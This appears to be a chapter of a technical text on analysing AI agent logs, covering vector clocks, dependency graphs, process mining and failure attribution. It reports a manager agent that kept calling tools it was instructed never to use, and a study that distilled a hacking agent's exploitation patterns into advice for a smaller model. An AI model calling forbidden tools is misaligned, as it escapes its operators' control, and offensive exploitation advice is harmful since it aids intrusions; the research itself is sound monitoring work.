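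## Which events could have influenced which

Sorting a log by time can mislead an analyst even when the log is complete, because each event seems to lead to the next. An agent may have acted before it received the information recorded on the line above. This is common when several agents work on one task, since messages between them take time to arrive, but it can also happen with a single agent. If the refund agent had requested the policy and the order in the same step, the log would list one lookup before the other, although the agent chose both before it had either result.

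### Happens-before and vector clocks

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there were language models. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that communicate by sending messages, such as computers in a network. In such a system it can be impossible to say which of two events came first. Lamport therefore defined a relation called "happened before" that doesn't rely on clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if

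- both belong to the same process and a comes first,
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or
- a chain of such links leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Despite its name, the happened-before relation is about influence more than time. If a happened before b, written a → b, then a could have affected b. Concurrent events could not have affected each other, even if one took place an hour earlier. The relation gives a partial order, called the causal order of the run.

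Suppose the shop splits the refund work among three agents. A policy agent looks up the rules, a refund agent works out the amount and a payment agent pays it. This time, the policy agent notices its mistake and sends a correction straight to the payment agent.

| Time | Event | Vector clock (policy, refund, payment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:01 | Policy agent opens the outdated policy | (1, 0, 0) |
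| 10:00:02 | Policy agent sends the 20% rate to the refund agent | (2, 0, 0) |
| 10:00:03 | Refund agent looks up the order | (0, 1, 0) |
| 10:00:04 | Refund agent receives the rate | (2, 2, 0) |
| 10:00:05 | Policy agent opens the current policy | (3, 0, 0) |
| 10:00:06 | Policy agent sends a correction to the payment agent | (4, 0, 0) |
| 10:00:07 | Refund agent tells the payment agent to pay €40 | (2, 3, 0) |
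| 10:00:08 | Payment agent receives the instruction | (2, 3, 1) |
| 10:00:09 | Payment agent pays €40 | (2, 3, 2) |
| 10:00:10 | Payment agent receives the correction | (4, 3, 3) |

A vector clock has one counter for each agent, all starting at 0. An agent adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole vector to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it adds 1 to its own counter, then sets every counter to the larger of its current value and the value in the message. Before the refund agent received the rate, its vector was (0, 1, 0). Adding 1 gave (0, 2, 0), and combining this with the message's (2, 0, 0) gave (2, 2, 0).

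Event a happened before event b exactly when their vectors differ and no entry in a's vector is larger than the same entry in b's. Opening the outdated policy, (1, 0, 0), could therefore have affected the payment, (2, 3, 2). Opening the current policy, (3, 0, 0), could not have affected it, because the first entry is larger than the payment's. The payment didn't happen before the current policy was opened either, because the payment's second entry is larger, so the two events are concurrent. The 2 at the start of the payment's vector means that only the policy agent's first two events could have reached the payment agent by then, and the policy agent didn't find the right rate until its third event.

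More accurate clocks would not change this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a time stamp as a range and trusting the order of two events only if their ranges don't overlap. If the shop's clocks are accurate to within a second, the policy agent certainly opened the current policy before the payment, but the payment agent still had no way of knowing that it had.

Lamport's own clocks give each event a single number. In the example, opening the current policy would get a 3 and the payment a 6, as could happen if the first had caused the second. No single-number system can show concurrency by giving concurrent events the same number. The payment is concurrent with both opening the current policy and sending the correction, so all three would need the same number, but the correction needs a higher number than opening the policy, which led to it.

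Vector clocks show which events could have influenced which. *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) credits Fidge and Mattern with inventing them independently in 1988–89, but Mattern later traced the idea to database research in the early 1980s. *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1994) explains why one counter per agent is enough. If each event carried a list of everything that could have affected it, the lists would grow throughout the run. But each agent's events form a sequence, so if its third event could have affected something, its first two could have as well. A single number can therefore replace the list of that agent's events.

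Schwarz and Mattern assume that processes share no memory, whereas agents often share files. If the policy agent saved the current rate in a shared file and the payment agent read it there, an analyst would have to treat the save as sending a message and the read as receiving it. Otherwise the vectors would wrongly show the two events as concurrent.

### Merging a patch before the bad news arrives

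An agent can also use the causal order to make decisions during a run. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent, the TestRunner, tests a patch, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it into the program. The required tests pass, and the Committer receives this result. The TestRunner keeps testing, finds a failure and sends an update. Before the update arrives, the Committer receives a proposal to merge the patch and has to decide.

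The failure did not happen before the decision in Lamport's sense. When the Committer decided, it had received the pass but no report of the failure, so its rule allows the merge. A log sorted by sending time, however, lists the pass, then the failure, then the decision. A monitor using that log would block the merge, and someone reading it later might accuse the Committer of ignoring a failed test.

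Bollig's Causal Past Logic is a language for writing such rules. Its operator @A(…) checks a condition at the latest visible event of agent A, which is the last event of A that could have influenced the decision. The part of the Committer's rule that concerns the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)

"Since" refers to the TestRunner's own history up to its latest visible event. That history must contain a pass, with no failed or pending status after it. Further testing has the status "checking", which doesn't cancel the pass. "Pending" marks the start of tests on a new patch. The full rule also requires the TestRunner's latest visible patch to be the one now proposed, and sets matching conditions for the security check.

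Each agent keeps a vector clock and a table of the latest results it has from every other agent, and attaches both to its messages. When an agent receives a message, it updates its entries for another agent only if the sender has more recent information about that agent, so a message that arrives late can't overwrite newer results. Bollig proved that at every event, the value each agent computes for a rule is exactly the value the logic defines, and checked the proof by computer in Lean. The merge rule took at most about 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a different rule, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

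The theorem guarantees that the Committer applies its rule correctly to what it could have known, but not that the merge is good. In the example, the patch is broken. The fair way to judge the Committer is by its visible past. The sorted log is still useful for improving the process because it shows that the TestRunner had already found the failure. The developers could, for instance, make the Committer ask for the latest test status before every merge.

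Writing these rules takes some care. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each, and all six final versions worked. In one attempt, the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, so the rule checked the history of the wrong agent. The model caught the mistake with its own tests.

### From possible influence to actual use

Happens-before is much less informative about a single agent that works one step at a time. Unless compaction has removed something, everything earlier is in the prompt, so every earlier step could have influenced every later one. A run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, which is 15 for the refund run and 2,145 for a run of 66 steps, the average length of the failed runs that Canale and Soulis kept.

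To narrow this down, analysts draw a dependency graph, also called a provenance graph, which links each step only to the earlier ones it depends on. The refund run has five such links.

| Link | What the later step used |
| --- | --- |
| 1 → 3 | The order number in the complaint |
| 2 → 4 | The 20% rate |
| 3 → 4 | The price of €200 |
| 4 → 5 | The amount of €40 |
| 5 → 6 | The confirmation that the refund was paid |

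Tracing the links back from the payment leads to the calculation, and from there separately to the outdated policy and to the order and the complaint. Linking each step only to the next would include 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, where nothing passed between the steps. It would also miss 1 → 3, as well as 2 → 4, which carried the wrong rate. Some research software does this. *ASCon*, a method for assigning blame in multi-agent runs by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), links consecutive steps and calls each link a direct execution dependency.

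Logs rarely record the real links between events, so analysts have to recover them. Explicit references are the easiest to find. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that collects identifiers, file names and web addresses from each tool's response and adds a link whenever one of them appears in the arguments of a later call. Weaker clues, such as a shared search term, produce only candidate links. A language model then suggests changes to the graph, and the software accepts only those that are consistent with the order of events and the graph's format. Users can always tell whether a link comes from an exact match or from the model.

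In one demonstration, an agent had to calculate a transition frequency of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows that one constant depended on several separate quantities. The agent used this constant in two energy calculations and combined their results into the answer. Related calls like these can be far apart in the log.

Analysts can also look for any value that appears in one tool's result and in a later call, but many such matches are accidental. In the refund run, 200 is the price of the order and also the status code web servers return for a successful request. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes using a language model to reject matches on common dates, status codes and short numbers, and on values the user had already supplied.

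*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns repeated runs into mostly fixed programs. The system applies a stricter condition, accepting a link only if no other source could have supplied the value. The refund agent's payment call, for example, would probably include the order number, which is in both the complaint and the order record. The system would mark such a link as "suspected" and would not use it to determine the order of the steps.

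Exact matching also misses real links. The agent may write 0.2 where the policy has 20%, or change its plan because of an error message without copying anything from it. A language model can judge such cases from the content of the steps, the agent's goal and the feedback it received. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether the later step would have been impossible or clearly wrong without the earlier one, and to leave links out by default.

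The result also depends on what counts as a link. The refund agent opened the policy because of the complaint, even though no value passed between the two steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang et al.) distinguishes what triggered a step from what the step used. A graph of triggers would include the link 1 → 2.

### How often recovered links are right

Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten runs, but so far describe their results only as promising. El Yadouni and Li give figures for T1, a collection of dialogues about travel tasks. Each dialogue comes with a plan written as program code, so the true dependencies are known. The training set contains 15,775 of these dependencies.

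| Method | Share of recovered links that are correct | Share of true links recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link each call to the next | 58% | 91% |
| Link each call to all later ones | 23% | almost 100% |
| Match values and choose the most recent possible source | 93% | 94% |

Matching values is clearly better than relying on order, but 93% is probably too optimistic for real logs. A program generated the dialogues from templates, and El Yadouni and Li replaced each variable with a token that stayed the same throughout the dialogue, so a shared token almost always meant a real dependency. The method only had to find which earlier call produced the token, from 8.2 candidates on average. Choosing a candidate at random reduced the share of correct links to 40%. The good result therefore comes mainly from choosing the most recent source, not from the paper's main idea of ruling out alternatives.

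A language model applying the full method got 248 of 250 links right in a single run on a different sample. El Yadouni and Li did not release the individual answers, so nobody else can check them. They also report 99% on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but they built its reference answers with the same assumption that the method uses, and they now call this result a consistency check.

If the true dependencies are unknown, one might test a graph by its usefulness, for example in predicting which runs fail. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) did this with six collections of customer-service, coding and web runs. For each collection, a simple model predicted failure first from the size of the run alone, then from its size and four measures of the dependency graph, such as the length of its longest chain. The score, as in King and colleagues' study, was the probability that the model ranked a random failed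 run as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Adding the graph measures raised the score in three of the six collections. The largest increase, from 0.66 to 0.80, was in SWE-Gym, a set of coding runs.

Zhao then rewired the graphs, keeping each step's number of links to earlier steps but changing which steps they led to. These false graphs predicted failure about as well as the recovered ones in all six collections. For SWE-Gym, linking each step to the one before did even better, at 0.83. A graph can therefore help to predict failure even if its links are wrong. Correct links might still help, because the rewiring could not change two of the four measures, and a different model might make better use of the links.

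### Influence without a link, and links without influence

Even a perfect record of what each step used would not show what influenced the model, because any text in the prompt may have affected an action even if the action doesn't refer to it. In Serval's ledger experiment, for instance, irrelevant text made the counter fail, but a dependency graph would not link that text to the failure.

Assuming that every step depends on all earlier ones covers this possibility, but the graph contains no more information than the number of steps. Zhao found that such graphs added nothing to predictions based on size in five of the six collections. In the sixth, SWE-Gym, they helped only because the graph measures expressed size in a different form.

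Two steps can be linked even if the first made no difference to the second. Zhao grades links by the evidence for them. A link is observed if the log shows the access to a shared resource, declared if extra logging recorded it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. Even an observed link shows only that both steps touched the same resource. In the runs from τ-bench, one of the two customer-service collections, the log did not show which database read led to a change, so Zhao linked each change to all earlier reads.

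The agent's own explanations are also unreliable evidence of what influenced it. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. They treat dependence as a claim about what the agent would have done without the earlier item, which an analyst always has to infer, for instance by removing the item and running the agent again.

El Yadouni and Li corrected one of their own conclusions in this way. They had studied three runs in which an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo. The agent found the other person in the app's list of friends in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third, so they concluded that a program for this task needed both methods. When they executed the steps, the phone's contacts alone were enough in all three cases. The logs had recorded which method the agent used each time, but not whether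 the other would have worked.

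## Finding recurring patterns across many runs

A dependency graph describes one run. A shop with 10,000 refund runs also wants to know what its agent usually does, where runs branch and what the failed runs have in common. Process mining, which was developed for business processes such as loan applications, answers these questions from event logs. Raw steps contain names, amounts and search terms that rarely recur, so the analyst first replaces each step with a label from a small set of event types, then models the order of the labels.

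### Choosing the labels

The vocabulary limits which patterns an analyst can find. Step 2 of the refund run could be labelled "tool call", "open policy" or "open outdated policy", and only the last would let the shop discover that its failed runs share the outdated version. But a narrow label occurs in fewer runs, so patterns that include it are harder to distinguish from chance.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) sorts coding agents' actions under 13 labels, many of which include the action's result. On a bug with a one-line fix, two agents took 37 and 36 actions. The successful agent edited the code once, while the other edited it many times and produced 28 syntax errors. A single label for all edits would show the repeated editing but not the syntax errors.

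Gao and colleagues built a more general vocabulary, Act-ONOMY, from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has 10 actions, such as planning and retrieval, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. They applied it to 100 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. SWE-agent's developers had grouped its frequent commands into five categories: reproducing the bug, finding the file, finding the line, editing and submitting. Act-ONOMY also covers the text the model writes between commands, so the new labels included planning, evaluating results and reflecting on earlier steps. An analyst can use these labels to check whether failed runs contain less evaluation, which is not possible with the command categories alone.

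Labels are useful only if different people would assign them the same way. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences from papers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model and one of the researchers reached 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. This is good agreement, but the sample was small, and sentences from papers are probably clearer than raw logs.

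*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes a tool that can also derive the categories from the runs themselves. The tool found that in successful attempts, SWE-agent tended to confirm a proposed fix by executing something before changing the code, while in failed ones it often relied on unchecked assumptions. Either kind of vocabulary can go out of date. If the shop replaces the tool "open policy" with "search policies", old patterns disappear from the log even if the agent works as before. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

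### A graph of five refund runs

Suppose the shop labels five short runs with five event types.

| Run | Events in order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | complaint, policy, order, calculate, pay | pass |
| 2 | complaint, order, policy, calculate, pay | pass |
| 3 | complaint, policy, order, calculate, pay | pass |
| 4 | complaint, order, policy, calculate, policy, calculate, pay | fail |
| 5 | complaint, policy, order, calculate, policy, calculate, policy, calculate, pay | fail |

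A directly-follows graph has one node for each event type and an arrow from one node to another if the second event type ever came immediately after the first. The probability of each transition is the number of times it occurred divided by the total number of transitions out of the same node.

| Transition | Count in passed runs | Count in failed runs | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complaint → policy | 2 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% |
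| complaint → order | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| policy → order | 2 | 1 | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| policy → calculate | 1 | 4 | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| order → calculate | 2 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% |
| order → policy | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| calculate → pay | 3 | 2 | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| calculate → policy | 0 | 3 | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The last row shows a loop that occurs only in the failed runs: the agent calculates a refund, goes back to the policy and calculates again. Five runs are too few to establish that the loop is connected to failure. If it were unrelated and occurred in two runs at random, there would be a one in ten chance that those were the two failed runs.

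The graph also contains a loop from policy to order and back to policy, which no run took. The loop appears because the graph combines three runs that went from policy to order with two that went from order to policy. An analyst therefore has to check any suspicious loop against the runs themselves. Classical process mining treats two steps as independent when they occur in both sequences, as El Yadouni and Li explain, and that is correct here.

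*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes software that turned the logs of 3,973 coding runs, averaging 35,664 lines each, into graphs of about 35 nodes on average. The graphs made it much easier to spot agents that kept searching or testing on difficult tasks without making progress.

### How much of the past a model keeps

The graph and its probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next event depends only on the current one. This assumption is wrong in the five runs. After "policy", the chain gives "order" a probability of 37.5%, whatever came before. Yet the agent looked up the order all three times it opened the policy straight after the complaint, and calculated all five times it opened the policy straight after the order or a calculation. A chain that used the last two events would have made no mistakes after "policy". But using more past events requires more data, because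 24 event types allow 576 possible pairs and 13,824 possible triples.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how much knowing earlier events helps predict the next one in SWE-agent's runs. Without history, the uncertainty about the next event was 2.16 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). Knowing the last event reduced it to 1.06 bits, the last two to 0.80 and the last three to 0.79. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking the assumption before using a chain. Its method compares one-event memory with two-event memory and tests whether the chain predicts when runs succeed. The second test can reveal, for example, that the agent behaves differently early and late in a run. So far, the method has passed its own checks only on artificial sets of runs.

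Automata learning uses the data to determine which parts of the past to keep. It starts with a tree in which every distinct beginning of a run has its own state, then merges states. An algorithm called Alergia merges two states if it finds no statistically reliable difference in what follows them. In the refund example, opening the policy after the complaint and opening it after a calculation lead to different next steps, so Alergia would keep them as separate states if it had enough runs to detect the difference, and would otherwise merge them.

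A hidden Markov model assumes that the agent is always in one of a fixed number of unobserved states, and that what comes next depends only on the current state. Each state produces events with its own probabilities. One state might correspond to routine work and another to repeating steps without progress, and both could produce the event "open policy". Fitting the model's probabilities takes more than counting, as *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) points out. The usual algorithm, Baum-Welch, starts with guessed probabilities, estimates how likely each state was at each step, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats. The resulting states have no names, so the analyst has to work out what they mean.

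### What a simple graph can predict

Cho and colleagues built their automata from twelve public collections of runs, including coding, web and customer-service work. They also start with a tree, but they merge all states reached by the same event type and drop most transitions that occurred only once. This gives a directly-follows graph with an added starting state, so each state reflects only the most recent event. The graphs have between 7 and 43 states. On average, at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs followed a transition already in the graph.

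The researchers first tested whether the graph helps a language model predict an agent's next step. On eight of the collections, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the run so far, plus either the graph's probabilities or typical sequences that an existing method, Agent Workflow Memory, had extracted from successful runs. Its predictions were more accurate with the graph on all eight, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points, and six of the differences were statistically significant. Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the graph. On retail tasks, it was 27.6% with neither aid, 52.9% with Agent Workflow Memory, 65.1% with a short list of the graph's likely continuations, and 52.2% with a description of the whole graph. The researchers chose the short format using the retail tasks, so the 65.1% is probably slightly inflated, but they didn't use the other seven collections to make that choice.

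A classifier predicted failure from statistics for each state, such as how often the run visited it and how often errors occurred there, and from a measure of how surprising the run's transitions were. The surprise of a transition with probability P is −log₂ P bits. In the refund example, one can estimate P from the three passed runs, adding 1 to each count so that no transition has a probability of zero. The transition from "calculate" to "pay" has a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 1/2 and a surprise of 1 bit. The transition from "calculate" to "policy" has a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits.

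The classifier had a probability of between 0.774 and 0.941 of ranking a random failed run above a random successful one on the eight collections of real runs with usable outcomes. For SWE-agent the figure was 0.799, compared with 0.720 for simpler statistics such as length and event counts. But when the graph was compared with a full set of sequence statistics, using the same simple classifier for both, the scores were 0.813 and 0.793, so most of the signal is available without the graph. Longer memory didn't improve the results. Using the last two events for the surprise measures lowered the scores by 0.021 on average, and statistics based on Alergia's larger automata did worse on eight of nine collections, probably because each state had fewer observations.

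Cho and colleagues also tried stopping SWE-agent's runs early, using a rule based on how often the agent returned to earlier states and how many different states it had visited. The rule fired after 32% of a run on average. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 84.3% of all runs. These figures imply that the rule would also have stopped about 84% of the successful runs. Flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 (0.914 against 0.904), a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged runs that failed.

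*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used Alergia, with a vocabulary created by a language model. A hacking agent attacked each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines 20 times. On one machine, after finding a permission it could exploit, the agent exploited it immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest, a pattern that no single run could have revealed. The researchers then turned the learned chains into advice for a much smaller model. Without advice, this model took full control of a machine in 3 of 60 attempts. With the best of four kinds of advice it succeeded in 17 of 60, and with the other three kinds in only 1 to 5. The smaller model attacked the same machines, so the test shows that the chains contained useful information about them, but not whether the advice would help on other machines.

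### When difficulty makes a step look harmful

The loop in the five refund runs is a common pattern in failed runs. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. On three benchmarks, such steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in one agent's failed runs. They also occurred in successful runs, so the paper treats them as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure. Retrying can also be a poor clue to whether a run will fail. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

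Even a pattern that is much more common in failed runs may be harmless or helpful. For example, the shop might examine 200 refund runs and find that agents reopen the policy mainly on hard complaints.

| Complaints | Passed after reopening the policy | Passed without reopening it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy ones | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| 100 hard ones | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
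| All 200 | 55 of 100 (55%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

Runs in which the agent reopens the policy have a success rate 10 points higher on each kind of complaint, but 30 points lower when both kinds are pooled. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both whether the agent reopens the policy and whether it succeeds. Pooling tasks of different difficulty also made the hazard curve for METR's tasks misleading.

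The length of coding runs is a real example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. The researchers also compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones.

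The second comparison is also confounded, because stronger agents may simply take more steps, so it doesn't show that longer runs are better. Separating the two explanations would require many runs by the same agent on the same task, and the study had only one run per agent on each task. With repeated runs, an analyst can at least group tasks by success rate and compare runs within each group. *Last Step Matters* (2026) did this with eight runs per research task. Agents changed their approach in 95.0% of runs on hard tasks and 64.1% on easy ones, so without the grouping, comparing runs with and without a change would partly compare hard tasks with easy ones.

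In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the order of an agent's work was more consistently related to success than the length of its run. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). So did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50), although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps spent on testing. Each agent's habits barely changed with the size of the required fix, so task difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but the underlying model's ability remains a likely one. A better model may both read more and write better code, so forcing a weak agent to delay its first edit might achieve little.

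### Equal scores, different ways of working

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, asked whether agents with the same success rate also work in the same way. Their collection has 143,209 runs from 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. Among these combinations, they found 60 pairs with the same scaffold but different models, and with solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared the two agents in each pair on six measures of behaviour, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring code and the number of tests run.

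An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so some differences would appear even between two sets of its own runs. To find out how many, Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split each agent's runs randomly in half and compared the halves in the same way.

| Measures with a clear difference | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with similar solve rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 30.5% | 100% |
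| At least 2 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Neither chance nor differences in the tasks can explain the right-hand column, since both agents in a pair attempted the same tasks, although they may have solved different ones. Labelling errors are a smaller worry. No person checked the labels. The rules that assigned them matched a consensus of six language models on the main type of action in 82.4% of cases, but on the type of file change in only 68.8%.

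The researchers also summarised each combination as a profile of eight features, leaving out its success, its number of actions and the names of its tools. Using a profile from one half of the code repositories, they picked out the same combination among 111 in the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by guessing. Differences in which tasks each combination attempted may explain part of this accuracy.

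Behaviour depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic scaffold and 92.4% in Claude Code. Cho and colleagues argue that the scaffold shapes an agent's behaviour more than the model does, because graphs built from one model's customer-service runs covered at least 96% of the steps in other models' runs. Their finding is compatible with the coding results because the two studies measured different things. The graphs record whether a transition ever occurs, which depends largely on the available tools, while Badertdinov and Golubev measured how often agents do each thing.

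### Inferring causes from timing

Causal process discovery compares the times of events across many runs to infer which events trigger which others. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for it with a bank that accepts a loan, then e-mails the customer and archives the file at the same time. Archiving takes longer, so the e-mail usually appears first in the log. A directly-follows graph may therefore make archiving look dependent on the e-mail, although both depend only on the acceptance.

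Their method uses an algorithm called LiNGAM. If event A triggers event B, then

t(B) = β · t(A) + e

where t is the time of an event and e is B's own delay, which has nothing to do with A's time. LiNGAM predicts B's time from A's and checks whether the remaining error is independent of A's time, then does the same in the opposite direction. If the error is independent in only one direction, that is the direction of the cause. This works because delays rarely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, for which both directions would look equally good. In the loan example, the times of the e-mail and the archiving are unrelated once the time of the acceptance is taken into account, so the method draws no arrow between them.

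*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied the method to AI agents at IBM. Three agents (a manager, a calculator and one that broke formulas into parts) worked out 1 + 2 − 3 · 4/5 in 290 runs. The manager had instructions to delegate and never call tools, but it called them in most runs. The causal graph also branched after the division, with either the calculator or the manager doing the addition. A language model searched the instructions for a rule that would explain this and found only the prescribed order of operations, which doesn't determine which agent does each step.

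The researchers then gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. The calls stopped only after they also tightened the wording of its instructions. Rerunning the agents with changed instructions gives better evidence of a cause than the graph does, and a simple count would have been enough to find the forbidden calls. The graph was useful for showing where in the process one agent handed control to the other.

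They also calculated how many runs such an analysis needs. For 95% confidence and a margin of error of E, estimating the share p of runs that take a branch requires

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/E²

runs through that point. With a margin of five percentage points, this came to about 157, and they had 122. Seeing a branch that only 1% of runs take requires more. The chance of missing it in n runs is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 runs.

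For most agents, timing is weak evidence of what a step contributed. The refund agent works one step at a time, so a slow policy lookup delays the order lookup, and the method may draw an arrow between them even though no information passed from one to the other. LiNGAM also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects several events at once, but a hard complaint or a slow server could lengthen many steps. The IBM team kept difficulty constant by using the same formula in all 290 runs, so its findings apply only to that formula.

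## Naming the step that went wrong from the record alone

Comparing thousands of runs can show what failures have in common, but a shop that paid €40 instead of €20 wants to know where that one run went wrong. Failure attribution means naming the responsible agent and the decisive step of a failed run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition behind most of this work: the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund run, correcting step 2, 4 or 5 would have led to a €20 payment, so the decisive step is step 2, where the agent opened the outdated policy.

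In most attribution methods, a person or a model reads only the log and judges what a correction would have changed, without restarting the run to check.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 together with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs on general assistant tasks. In 126 of the runs, a program had put together the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, going over the runs several times until they agreed. The 126 runs are short, with at most ten steps, while the 58 are long, averaging 52 steps and reaching 130, according to Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

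In the first results, the best methods named the labelled step in only 25.5% of short runs and 8.8% of long ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Naming the agent at fault is easier because one agent often takes many of the steps. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected, a model that read the whole log of a long run found the agent half of the time and the step 5% of the time.

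### Asking a model to judge the log

The simplest method is whole-log judging, in which a model receives the task and the complete log and names the agent and the step in one answer. In step-by-step judging, the model receives the run one step at a time and judges after each step whether the decisive error has just happened. In binary search, the model chooses which half of the run contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on all 184 runs, using three recent models as judges.

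| Method | Right agent | Right step | At most one step off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% |

In about 30% of the runs, the whole-log judge missed the labelled step by exactly one. It may therefore lose many points by miscounting steps or choosing an adjacent step, even when its analysis of the run is roughly right.

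Stronger models do much better even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several commercial models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the labelled step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. They used only part of the benchmark and don't state the number of runs, but all their percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones. On those counts, Opus 4.8 would have been right in 11 of the 28 long runs (95% interval about 24% to 58%), and Terra and Opus 5 in ten each. A difference of one run is too small to rank the top models reliably on long runs.

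Wang and colleagues found that giving the judge the correct answer to the task raised the accuracy of step-by-step judging on the short runs from 17.8% to 27.4%. A business often doesn't have that answer, only a complaint that something went wrong.

### Tracing an error through the run

A judge can easily blame a symptom, such as the payment in the refund run, instead of the mistake that caused it. Several methods therefore reconstruct how an error moved from step to step before identifying its source.

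Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first builds a dependency graph. Some links follow from the format of the log, such as those between a tool request and its result, and a model adds the rest, noting what each later step used. For long runs, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest. It then marks every step that may have broken a requirement of the task and traces where the problem came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. Finally, it chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

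In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five, when the correct count was six. DeFA linked the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out and counted the film below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*, instead. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the human experts had, because the retrieved table was right and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

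DeFA found the labelled step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the 184 runs, depending on the model, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 or more steps. With GLM-5.2, the candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of all runs, so most of the misses happened in the final choice. Removing the links from that choice, with the same candidates, lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. This also removed the written explanations attached to the links, so the test doesn't establish that the links themselves are right. There is reason for caution, because false graphs in *GRADE* predicted failure about as well as the recovered ones.

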